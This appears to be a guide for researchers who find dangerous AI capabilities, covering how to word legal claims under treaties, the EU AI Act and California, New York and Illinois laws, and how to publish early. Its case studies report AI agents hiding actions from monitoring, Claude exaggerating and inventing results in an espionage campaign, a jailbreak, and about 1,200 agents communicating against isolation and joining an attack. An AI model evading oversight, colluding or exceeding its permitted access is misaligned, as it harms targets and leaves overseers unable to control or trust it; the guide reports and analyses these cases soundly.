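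The CWC also uses the general purpose criterion. It covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", except when they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include medical research and protection against chemical weapons. A technical group advising the treaty's organisation considered whether "production by synthesis" includes biological processes, and concluded that the term should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance.

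The two treaties differ more in enforcement than in coverage. The CWC has a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which receives declarations and sends inspectors. Ricin is on Schedule 1, the list of chemicals with the tightest controls. The treaty's lists help the OPCW decide what to monitor but do not limit the ban. If a redesigned toxin no longer counted as ricin under Schedule 1, a state still could not legally use it as a weapon, but the OPCW might know less about who was making it.

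For the same reason, a chemical that the OPCW does not monitor may still be illegal. A finder needs to consult the national authority that implements the CWC before making a scheduled chemical to check a model's prediction, even if the amount is tiny and the purpose is defensive.

### A cyber case

The team whose AI agent completed 4 of 20 simulated intrusions ran the experiment on its own network, so it raises no obvious issue of international law. But someone might later use the same model to break into a hospital in another country, and the team might then want to explain what international law requires.

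Someone looking for international rules to cite may first find the UN's norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. A group of government experts agreed on 11 of them in 2015, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Under one norm, states should not knowingly damage critical infrastructure. Under another, they should encourage the responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and the sharing of remedies. The norms are voluntary and not binding on their own.

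The reporting norm is still useful to a finder, because a government that supports it will find it awkward to threaten someone who has reported a flaw carefully. But the norm does not oblige an intelligence agency to disclose the flaws it knows about, or a company to respond to a report. It also concerns vulnerabilities in information technology, and a model's ability to attack networks may not count as one. A team could write "UN norms encourage states to support responsible reporting", but not "international law requires coordinated disclosure".

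States have agreed that binding international law, including the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace, but they dispute how. They disagree, for example, about sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. France and the Netherlands treat it as a rule that a cyber operation can violate. The United Kingdom said in 2018 that it did not see a specific rule of this kind for cyber operations, beyond the established ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. If a foreign intelligence service entered the hospital's network and only copied files, the French and British governments could accept the same facts and disagree about whether this broke international law, so a report should say whose view it is using.

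### "This state is responsible"

In international law, this claim means that an act counts as the state's own and breached one of the state's obligations. The standard reference is a set of articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. It is not a treaty, but courts often rely on it. The acts of a ministry, army or police force count as the state's, while those of private people generally count only in limited circumstances, such as when the state instructed them or controlled what they did.

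An internet address in a country does not prove any of this, because a criminal can rent a server there and an intelligence service can make an attack appear to come from somewhere else. The AI company's nationality does not prove it either. When an AI company's system gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, the company's home government did not become responsible just because the company was based there.

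A government can also be responsible for failing to act. If it knew that a group on its territory was making a biological weapon and did nothing, it could have breached Article IV of the BWC, even though the group's acts were not its own. How far governments must prevent private cyberattacks from their territory is more disputed. Either claim would need evidence of what the government knew and could have done, which an experiment on a model will not supply.

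The team in the worked example should therefore describe only what it can observe:

> The intrusion came through servers in Country A. We do not know who controlled the agent, and we have no evidence that a government directed it.

### Two conventions to check before citing

The UN General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It enters into force 90 days after the 40th ratification. Countries that join must, among other things, make unauthorised access to computer systems a crime, so the convention would affect a finder through each of those countries' criminal law. Security researchers have criticised the convention for doing too little to protect good-faith testing. It recognises the value of their work, but only to the extent that national law permits that work.

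The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime has been in force since 2004 and is open to countries outside Europe. The claim "There is no cybercrime treaty in force" would therefore be wrong even if the newer convention never entered into force.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, also has a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The convention takes effect roughly three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

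A finder should be careful about citing the AI convention as a ban on dangerous capabilities. The convention does not forbid anyone to build a model that can attack networks, even though such a model could lead to violations of people's rights. It does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

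Neither the UN cybercrime convention nor the AI convention was in force at the end of 2025. Each ratification can change their status, so an author should check the official treaty database on the day of publication and give the date in the sentence: "On [date], [number] of the 40 states needed had ratified the convention." A list of signatures or a news report about a signing ceremony does not show how many states have ratified.

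### Safer wording

The wording in this table is for short summaries, where there is no room for the full explanation.

| Claim | Problem | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "No treaty covers this" | A treaty can apply to a technology without naming it | "We found no treaty that specifically regulates this technology, but general bans on weapons still apply" |
| "This violates the treaty" | It needs a party, an article and facts that show a breach | "If a state party did this to make a weapon, it would breach Article I" |
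| "The treaty bans this model" | The BWC and CWC ban weapons, and the model has other uses | "The treaty bans using this model to make a weapon" |
| "There is a loophole" | The act may be illegal but hard to detect | "The ban applies, but no international body checks compliance" |
| "States are obliged to act" | The duty may leave the choice of measures to each state | "States must prevent this, and we recommend the following measure" |
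| "This state is responsible" | Location does not prove state control | "The activity came from this country, and we do not know who directed it" |
| "This country signed, so it is bound" | Most treaties also require ratification and entry into force | "This country has signed but had not ratified by [date]" |
| "UN rules require disclosure" | The cyber norms are voluntary | "UN norms encourage responsible reporting" |

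A finder does not need a lawyer to quote a treaty article accurately or to give the date a country ratified the treaty. They should consult an international lawyer before publishing any sentence that accuses a named state of a breach, tells a state it is legally bound to take a particular measure, or assures readers that an act is lawful. They should also do so before an experiment that involves making a controlled toxin or sending one across a border. The lawyer needs to see the exact sentence and the evidence for it, and the most useful question to ask them is what additional fact would make the sentence false.

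## Claims about national and EU law

Treaties bind states, so a claim about what an AI company or a researcher must do is usually about national law or European Union law, which can bind companies directly. Several of these laws now deal with dangerous AI capabilities, but most of their duties depend on what the developer did or on harm that someone suffered. An outsider's experiment rarely provides evidence of either, even when the result is alarming.

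### Five questions to answer first

1. **Which jurisdiction?** If a British team tests an American model that people also use in France, different laws may apply to the team, the developer and the users.
2. **On what date?** A law can be in force before all of its duties apply, and legislators may have amended it since a news report described it.
3. **Whom does it cover?** Many AI laws apply only to large developers, or to models that took more than a certain amount of computation to train.
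4. **What triggers the duty?** It may be the release of a model, a death, or a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.
5. **Who decides?** A regulator may investigate, but a court often has the final say.

A finder can often answer the questions about place, date and coverage from official documents, but the experiment rarely shows that anything has triggered a legal duty. Suppose a law requires developers to report any attack their models carry out on a power grid. A successful attack on a simulated grid suggests that the model could trigger the duty one day, but it hasn't done so yet. If the case is unclear, the regulator or the court decides.

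### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can designate other models. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

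These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An author should quote the consolidated text, which includes later amendments.

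An outside researcher's finding creates no duty for the researcher under these provisions. The provider doesn't normally have to report it either, because a contained test doesn't cause the harm that a "serious incident" requires, such as a death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

But the duty to assess and mitigate risks doesn't depend on an incident. A provider would find it hard to justify ignoring credible evidence of a new danger, though the Act leaves it some choice about how to respond. The finder can also send the evidence to the Commission's AI Office. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a suspected risk, and the Commission can then investigate but doesn't have to.

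A finder could therefore write:

> Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. We have sent this result to the provider as evidence for its assessment.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, in the amended version published by the New York State Senate (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on the same day as New York's, but some duties start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

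| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a developer to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having facts to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
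| When large developers must publish and follow a safety framework | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for breaching these duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

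In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalties in the table apply only to "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them. A smaller frontier developer still has to report incidents but would not face these penalties for failing to report.

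The three laws use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

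The deception category is the only one that requires no harm, but it excludes behaviour that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a laboratory demonstration will rarely qualify. One arguable exception is a test of a model's hacking skills in which the model unexpectedly hides its actions from the developer's monitoring, because the test was not designed to elicit deception. The developer would then have to consider whether the behaviour also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

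"Catastrophic risk" is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes information already public in a similar form from another source, so a model that repeats a textbook would not meet it.

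SB 53's reporting requirement covers only incidents. According to the law's opening findings, incident reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that threaten the public. A finder could mistake this statement of purpose for a duty to report dangerous capabilities. Legislators deliberately narrowed the reporting requirement. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments reduced some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

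The version matters when citing New York's law. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), an earlier text covered incidents that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That wording left more room for laboratory evidence than the narrower definition in the present version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). An author who relied on the 2025 summary would also overstate the maximum fine for a first violation by a factor of ten.

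Federal law might also override state AI laws. The White House proposed this in March 2026, but a 1 July copy of AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed the proposal as not enacted. Authors should check its status again on the day they publish.

### How a finding can matter without being an incident

None of the three state laws requires an outside researcher to report a finding. A researcher would have duties under them only as a frontier developer, and few researchers could afford to become one. New York's law also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

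A finder's message can still start the developer's reporting period. If the finder reports that an agent escaped from a test and someone was hurt as a result, the developer may have enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In New York or Illinois, it would then have 72 hours to report the incident. The finder should separate what they saw from what they suspect, and keep a dated copy of the message.

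Members of the public can also report incidents to the states. But the form requires them to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which is a legal argument. The states must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. A finder who has shown a capability without causing harm is better off writing to the developer and the public bodies that can test the result.

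Employees have more protection than outsiders. In California and Illinois, a frontier developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing these risks who have reasonable cause to believe a specific and substantial danger exists and report it to the authorities. An independent finder can't rely on that protection and may have only a company's safe harbour.

A result may also contradict something the developer has said. All three states forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If a company announced that its model could not complete a network attack and a team then showed otherwise, the company might have made the statement in good faith after running a worse test. It would have less excuse for repeating the statement after reading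 the team's evidence.

### Promises that people mistake for law

An AI developer's safety framework sets capability thresholds and describes the precautions the company will take at each one. A finder who says that a result crosses one of these thresholds is making a claim about the company's policy, not a legal finding, because the company chose the threshold and normally decides which tests count.

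SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish one of these frameworks and comply with it, so in California a broken promise can become a violation. If the company takes the precautions it promised, its model crossing a threshold is not a violation. A finder who thinks the company failed to take them should quote the framework and give the version's date, because companies can revise these documents as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. One drawback is that holding companies to their promises gives them a reason to promise less.

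Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which also set up the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, created a different kind of voluntary arrangement. Developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a licensing or approval requirement, and the 30 days end before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. It is therefore wrong to describe the arrangement as a compulsory 30-day review before public release.

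The arrangement covers models that the director of the National Security Agency has designated using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. An outside team can't tell from its own results whether a model qualifies. TechTarget questions whether participation will really be voluntary for companies that sell to federal agencies or want to. This concern about commercial pressure is reasonable, but a developer that declines to take part has not broken the order.

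The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that ignored it would break a public promise. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits from 2028, and a large developer that fails to arrange one can face a penalty. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other.

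### Four claims to avoid

**"The developer broke the law."** This needs a duty that applied to the developer on a particular date, and evidence of what the developer did. A capability test provides neither. Even if the company appears to have ignored its own framework, it may have taken precautions that outsiders can't see. The finder could write:

> The developer's framework of [date] promises additional safeguards at this level of capability. We do not know whether the developer has applied them.

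**"The developer is liable."** Liability is legal responsibility for harm, and someone usually has to prove that the harm happened and that the developer caused it in a way the law recognises. New York and Illinois state that their AI laws do not give private individuals a new right to sue. But the laws leave other legal remedies in place, so it would be equally wrong to write that victims could never sue. New York also lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible. A safer sentence is:

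> If someone used this capability to cause harm, a court might have to decide whether the developer was liable. We cannot answer that question from our experiment.

**"This is unregulated."** A law can apply to an AI system without mentioning AI. Legal commentary on Mondaq lists several such laws that apply to cybersecurity. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to fix vulnerabilities without delay and notify regulators within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting one. Data-protection law requires companies that handle personal data to take appropriate security measures. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats a failure to maintain reasonable security as an unfair or deceptive practice.

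These laws mostly regulate the companies that an attacker might target, or the makers of the software they use, and not a model's ability to attack. The commentary suggests that regulators may expect companies to update their defences as AI improves. A finding could therefore affect what counts as reasonable security for a hospital or a bank, even if it creates no duty for the AI developer. The finder can write:

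> As of [date], we found no rule in [jurisdiction] that requires a developer to report this capability. Laws on computer crime, data protection and product security may still apply to its use and to the systems it could be used to attack.

**"Our research was legal."** The authors would have to know that they complied with every relevant law and contract. Approval from a university ethics committee does not establish this, and neither does good intent. Permission can also expire. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts getting round software's technical locks, and security researchers rely on an exemption that the Copyright Office reviews every three years. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported that petitions for the 2027 to 2030 exemption were due on 24 August 2026. It is better to state the facts that made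 the work permissible:

> We ran the tests on a network that we own, with the developer's written permission. A lawyer reviewed the plan under English law before we began.

The authors should include that last sentence only if it is true and the lawyer agrees to it.

### What an accusation can cost the authors

A company that believes a report has falsely accused it of breaking the law can sue for defamation. In England, a business must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. Authors can defend themselves by proving that the statement was true or, in some cases, that it was an honest opinion or that publishing it was in the public interest. The Defamation Act 2013 also protects statements on scientific matters in peer-reviewed journals, unless the authors acted with malice. A preprint does not get that protection, because no independent expert has reviewed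 it before publication.

American law is more favourable to authors. A company that counts as a public figure must prove that the authors knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Even so, a small research team can spend more on defending itself against a weak claim than it spent on the original project.

An accusation also gives the company's lawyers a reason to study how the authors did the work. The report may contain evidence that the authors broke the terms of service, or that the agent reached a computer they did not own. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally, and it neither singles out nor exempts researchers. A finder who suspects a breach can send the facts to the regulator and let it draw the legal conclusion.

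### Export control and secrecy

Export-control laws restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and technical information to other countries. They can apply to an email or a shared folder as well as a shipment. American rules generally do not cover information that its owner has published for anyone to read, and European and British rules have similar exceptions for public information and basic scientific research. A report that contains only a result and its conditions will rarely need a licence.

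Details that a finder withholds from the public are more likely to cause legal trouble than published ones. A restricted file shared with a vetted researcher abroad is not public, so the exception for published information does not apply. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export. This risk is a reason to get legal advice before setting up tiered access, but it does not justify publishing a dangerous method.

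Whether a file needs an export licence depends on its contents. An international control list that many countries follow covers some technology for intrusion software, but exempts disclosing a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it. Disclosing a capability that has no flaw to fix may not qualify for that exemption. Control lists also cover technology for producing dangerous pathogens and toxins.

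Governments sometimes apply these rules to science. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing his work on the transmission of avian flu between mammals. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court later set that ruling aside without deciding whether such papers need a licence. The US government used export control in June 2026 to suspend access to Claude Fable 5, but this restricted a model, not a publication.

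Secrecy laws can apply to people who have never worked for a government. In the United States, information about nuclear weapon design can be secret from the moment someone creates it. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

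A finder can also become bound by secrecy while reporting a threat, for example by accepting an official's offer of a classified briefing on why the result matters. Before accepting, the finder should ask in writing which parts of their own work they could still publish, and make a dated record of everything they already know.

### The law in the worked example

The British team in the worked example plans to publish its result (4 successful intrusions in 20 runs) on 30 April 2027. By then the EU's enforcement powers and all three state laws will be in effect, except for the duties Illinois has postponed until 2028.

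The team may not know whether the laws cover this developer, because companies do not always publish how much computation they used. New York and Illinois will publish lists of large frontier developers that have filed the required disclosure statements. Being listed is useful evidence that a developer is covered, but a covered developer might be missing because it has not filed.

The experiment doesn't appear to have triggered a reporting duty. The agent attacked a network that the team owned, on the team's instructions, and harmed nobody. Nothing in the result suggests that the model deceived its developer. Four successes against an undefended simulation are weak evidence of a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Commission, the state attorneys general and the courts would decide any dispute.

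If the team needs to discuss the law at all, it could write:

> We do not allege that the developer broke any law. Our test ran on our own simulated network and harmed no one. On our reading of the texts in force on 30 April 2027, it was not a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act or a "critical safety incident" under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The EU Act separately requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. We do not know whether this requirement covers this model, but we have sent the developer our results to consider.

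## Publishing early without overstating the result

Finders often publish evidence of a capability threat before peer review, in which independent experts check a paper before a journal accepts it. Review can take months, and defenders may need the warning sooner. The tested models may also be out of date by the time a paper appears, as the mid-2025 models in Hong and colleagues' trial were.

Early publication makes a wrong conclusion more harmful. No referee has challenged the wording, and if the finder withholds the working detail, outside experts can't easily check the result. Officials may act before anyone has reproduced it, and a later correction may not reach everyone who believed the first version. Peer review would not remove these risks, because referees rarely repeat experiments, but they often notice when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence.

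### A university prototype mistaken for malware

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. ESET called the program PromptLock and had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis. ESET (2025) said that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work.

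Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University, and his colleagues built PromptLock to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the team uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing and that ESET found it there without knowing its origin. On 3 September, after hearing from the researchers, ESET explained the connection in a dated update at the top of its post, but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

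ESET had guessed correctly that PromptLock was a prototype, and its claim to a "first" is defensible if "ransomware" means a type of software, regardless of who wrote it. But many readers would assume criminals were involved. In its press release, ESET described ransomware that uses AI "to execute attacks", although it also called PromptLock a proof of concept.

The correction introduced a new mistake. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* said that ESET had claimed to find the program "in the wild", meaning in use by real attackers, but ESET's post had said the opposite.

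ESET could have avoided much of the confusion with a headline such as "Ransomware prototype of unknown origin uses a language model". The university team could have helped by putting its name and a contact address in the files. A finder who builds a dangerous prototype should add these details before uploading it to any shared service, or keep it off such services.

### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

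Another ransomware claim that year had much weaker support. The working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at the security company Safe Security. The summary said that AI "drives 80%" of ransomware attacks, but the body claimed only that 80.83% of the attacks came from groups that use AI.

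The paper lists eight groups whose attacks add up to 2,272, which is 80.83% of 2,811, so the percentage includes every attack by those groups. If a group had once used a chatbot to write an email, all its other attacks would count too. Supporting the summary would have required evidence that AI was used in each attack.

There was also little evidence that the groups used AI at all. The paper's table cites CISA advisories for four of the eight groups, which carried out 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, but Gooding (2025) points out that none of the CISA advisories cited in the paper mention AI. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both were 2017 programs that spread by following fixed instructions.

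Security researchers publicly attacked the paper about six months after its publication. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware groups, called its findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT Sloan then removed the paper and left a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", without specifying which claim was in doubt.

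Siegel said the paper's main points were that criminals' use of AI is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare. All three are reasonable, but if nobody has yet found a way to measure that use, the paper should not have put a percentage in its title.

By then other outlets had repeated the number. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* (2025) said that AI powered 80% of attacks. Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) said the statistic "isn't theoretical", and a copy from March 2026 still has no correction. TechRadar reported the withdrawal in a second article, but someone who finds the first through a search may never see it.

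Research on retracted papers suggests that many people hear an original claim but not its correction. In 2021 Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis found that popular papers received far more attention from news and social media before retraction than after it. This may be partly because people discuss papers most when they are new, so the finding does not prove that readers ignore corrections.

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reported a similar number from a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis. Clubic's *En France, 1 attaque par ransomware sur 5 aurait exploité les systèmes* (2026) reports that attackers used AI in 40% of the attacks and exploited the victim's own AI system in another 44%.

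Only the 40% measures criminals' own use of AI, so the 84% doesn't confirm the withdrawn figure. Even the 40% depends on what victims noticed or believed, and a victim usually can't tell whether a criminal used a chatbot to write an email. The equivalent figure in France was 1%. The difference might be real, or respondents in different countries might have guessed differently.

### An espionage report that outsiders could not check

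The ransomware paper included enough of its figures for critics to find the mistake. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gave outsiders much less to check. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code tool to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and said the Chinese state sponsored it. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its report in November.

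According to Anthropic, GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations and broke into "a handful" of them. Anthropic said AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention.

The report acknowledges that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. But Anthropic also wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" in other companies' models, though it said in the same sentence that it could see only how people used Claude.

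The 80% to 90% estimate is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the number and speed of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not show the calculation. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. But people also chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, so humans were still in charge if the measure is who made these decisions.

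According to CyberScoop, Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that let other organisations search their own records for the same attacker. He also said that the techniques were off-the-shelf and left outsiders little to validate. An Ars Technica article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6647* (2025), reported that other researchers questioned the claim of 90% autonomy.

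The complaint is fair, but it does not show that Anthropic was wrong. The company may have given victims and authorities more detail privately, and attackers who use ordinary tools can leave few distinctive traces. Still, someone outside the company should check a claim to be first. Anthropic could have asked a government body or another security company to examine the records and publicly confirm the main figures.

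Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Making Cyberattacks More Autonomous And Dangerous* (2026) reports that the share Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. This makes the espionage report more plausible but does not confirm it independently, because Anthropic chose the accounts and scored the risks itself. The share could also have risen because the company got better at catching skilled attackers.

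### 40,000 molecules on a computer

The practical importance of an accurate result can still be disputed. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that drug-discovery software had taken less than six hours to generate 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for predicted toxicity. These included VX, a nerve agent, and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

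The team made none of the molecules and did not assess whether anyone could make them. The claim "AI invented 40,000 chemical weapons" would be wrong because some of the molecules were already known, the toxicity of the new ones was only predicted, and a toxic molecule is not a weapon until someone makes it, keeps it stable and has a way to deliver it.

Sceptics argue that a longer list of candidate poisons helps an attacker very little, because the known ones are dangerous enough and the hard part is making and handling them. One reply is that a new molecule might not be on the lists that chemical suppliers check, which could make its ingredients easier to obtain. The experiment can't settle this argument because it stopped at the design stage. A fair conclusion would be that the software quickly proposed molecules it predicted to be highly toxic, and that nobody had tested whether this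 makes an attack easier.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government acted on a finding about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within about three days of the model's release. Official statements establish the main events, but most of the information about the reasons comes from Anthropic or unnamed sources.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is dated 12 June, the day the order arrived. It says the government, citing national security, had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also confirmed in a post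 on X that the government had relaxed the controls (quoted in Bove, 2026).

Other parts of the story are less certain:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The order gave no specific details of the security concern | Anthropic |
| The concern was a narrow jailbreak, which had revealed only minor software flaws that were already known | Anthropic |
| Researchers at Amazon alerted officials | *The Wall Street Journal* |
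| Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model | An unnamed source familiar with the company, who spoke to *Fortune* |
| A single new safety filter ended the dispute, after a government testing centre reviewed the safeguards | Tom's Hardware, citing a company blog post for part of its account |

The second and third claims appear in eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, the fourth in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), and the last in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

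Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the jailbreak narrow. If one filter really was enough to block it, that supports the description, but a jailbreak that works for only one kind of request can still be serious if the model's answer is dangerous enough. The government's order covered foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone else because it had no other way to comply immediately, so it would be inaccurate to write that the government banned the model worldwide.

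A finder should word a private warning as carefully as a published paper, because officials may act on the warning alone. The warning should say how many kinds of request the method works on, what the model produced and whether other available models can do the same. Anthropic argued that other models could. If the original warning had included that comparison, officials could have weighed the argument before issuing the order.

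### How METR marked its limits

About six weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR published its account of the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It is a good model for an early report because readers can usually tell what the investigators measured, what they inferred and what they took on trust. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

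The report describes its answers as "preliminary" and uses different wording for different kinds of evidence:

| Wording | What it refers to | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| "Roughly 1200 agents" | The number that used the message board | Records of the messages |
| "Seemed primarily motivated by" | Why the agents attacked | The agents' written reasoning, which the investigators had to interpret |
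| "OpenAI stated" | Facts about OpenAI's own systems | The company's word |
| "Cannot rule out" | Whether agents had altered records of their own actions | The investigators looked and found no successful case, but some data was missing |

"Cannot rule out" is often empty, since researchers can rarely rule anything out completely. METR makes it informative by saying where the investigators looked and why they might have missed something. The investigators estimated how complete their data was by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

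The investigators are equally open about their methods. There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the incident, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. The summary near the start of the report calls the agents "often-unreliable", so someone who reads only the summary still learns of the problem.

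The team substantially revised its report after OpenAI invited it back twice and provided more data. The report also identifies which results came from the smaller, earlier dataset and could not be repeated on the full one.

The report still depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some editing decisions. They say they stand by their conclusions, and these disclosures let readers judge how much the arrangement matters.

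One investigator had more alarming views and published them separately, in an essay on the website Planned Obsolescence. The investigator called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. Publishing separately let the investigator speak freely without giving readers who reject the prediction a reason to reject the report's evidence.

Short summaries still lose some precision. In a thread that Greenblatt (2026) reprinted, "roughly 700" agents became "700 agents". That change is harmless, but the investigators made it even when summarising their own work.

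### When caution hides a danger

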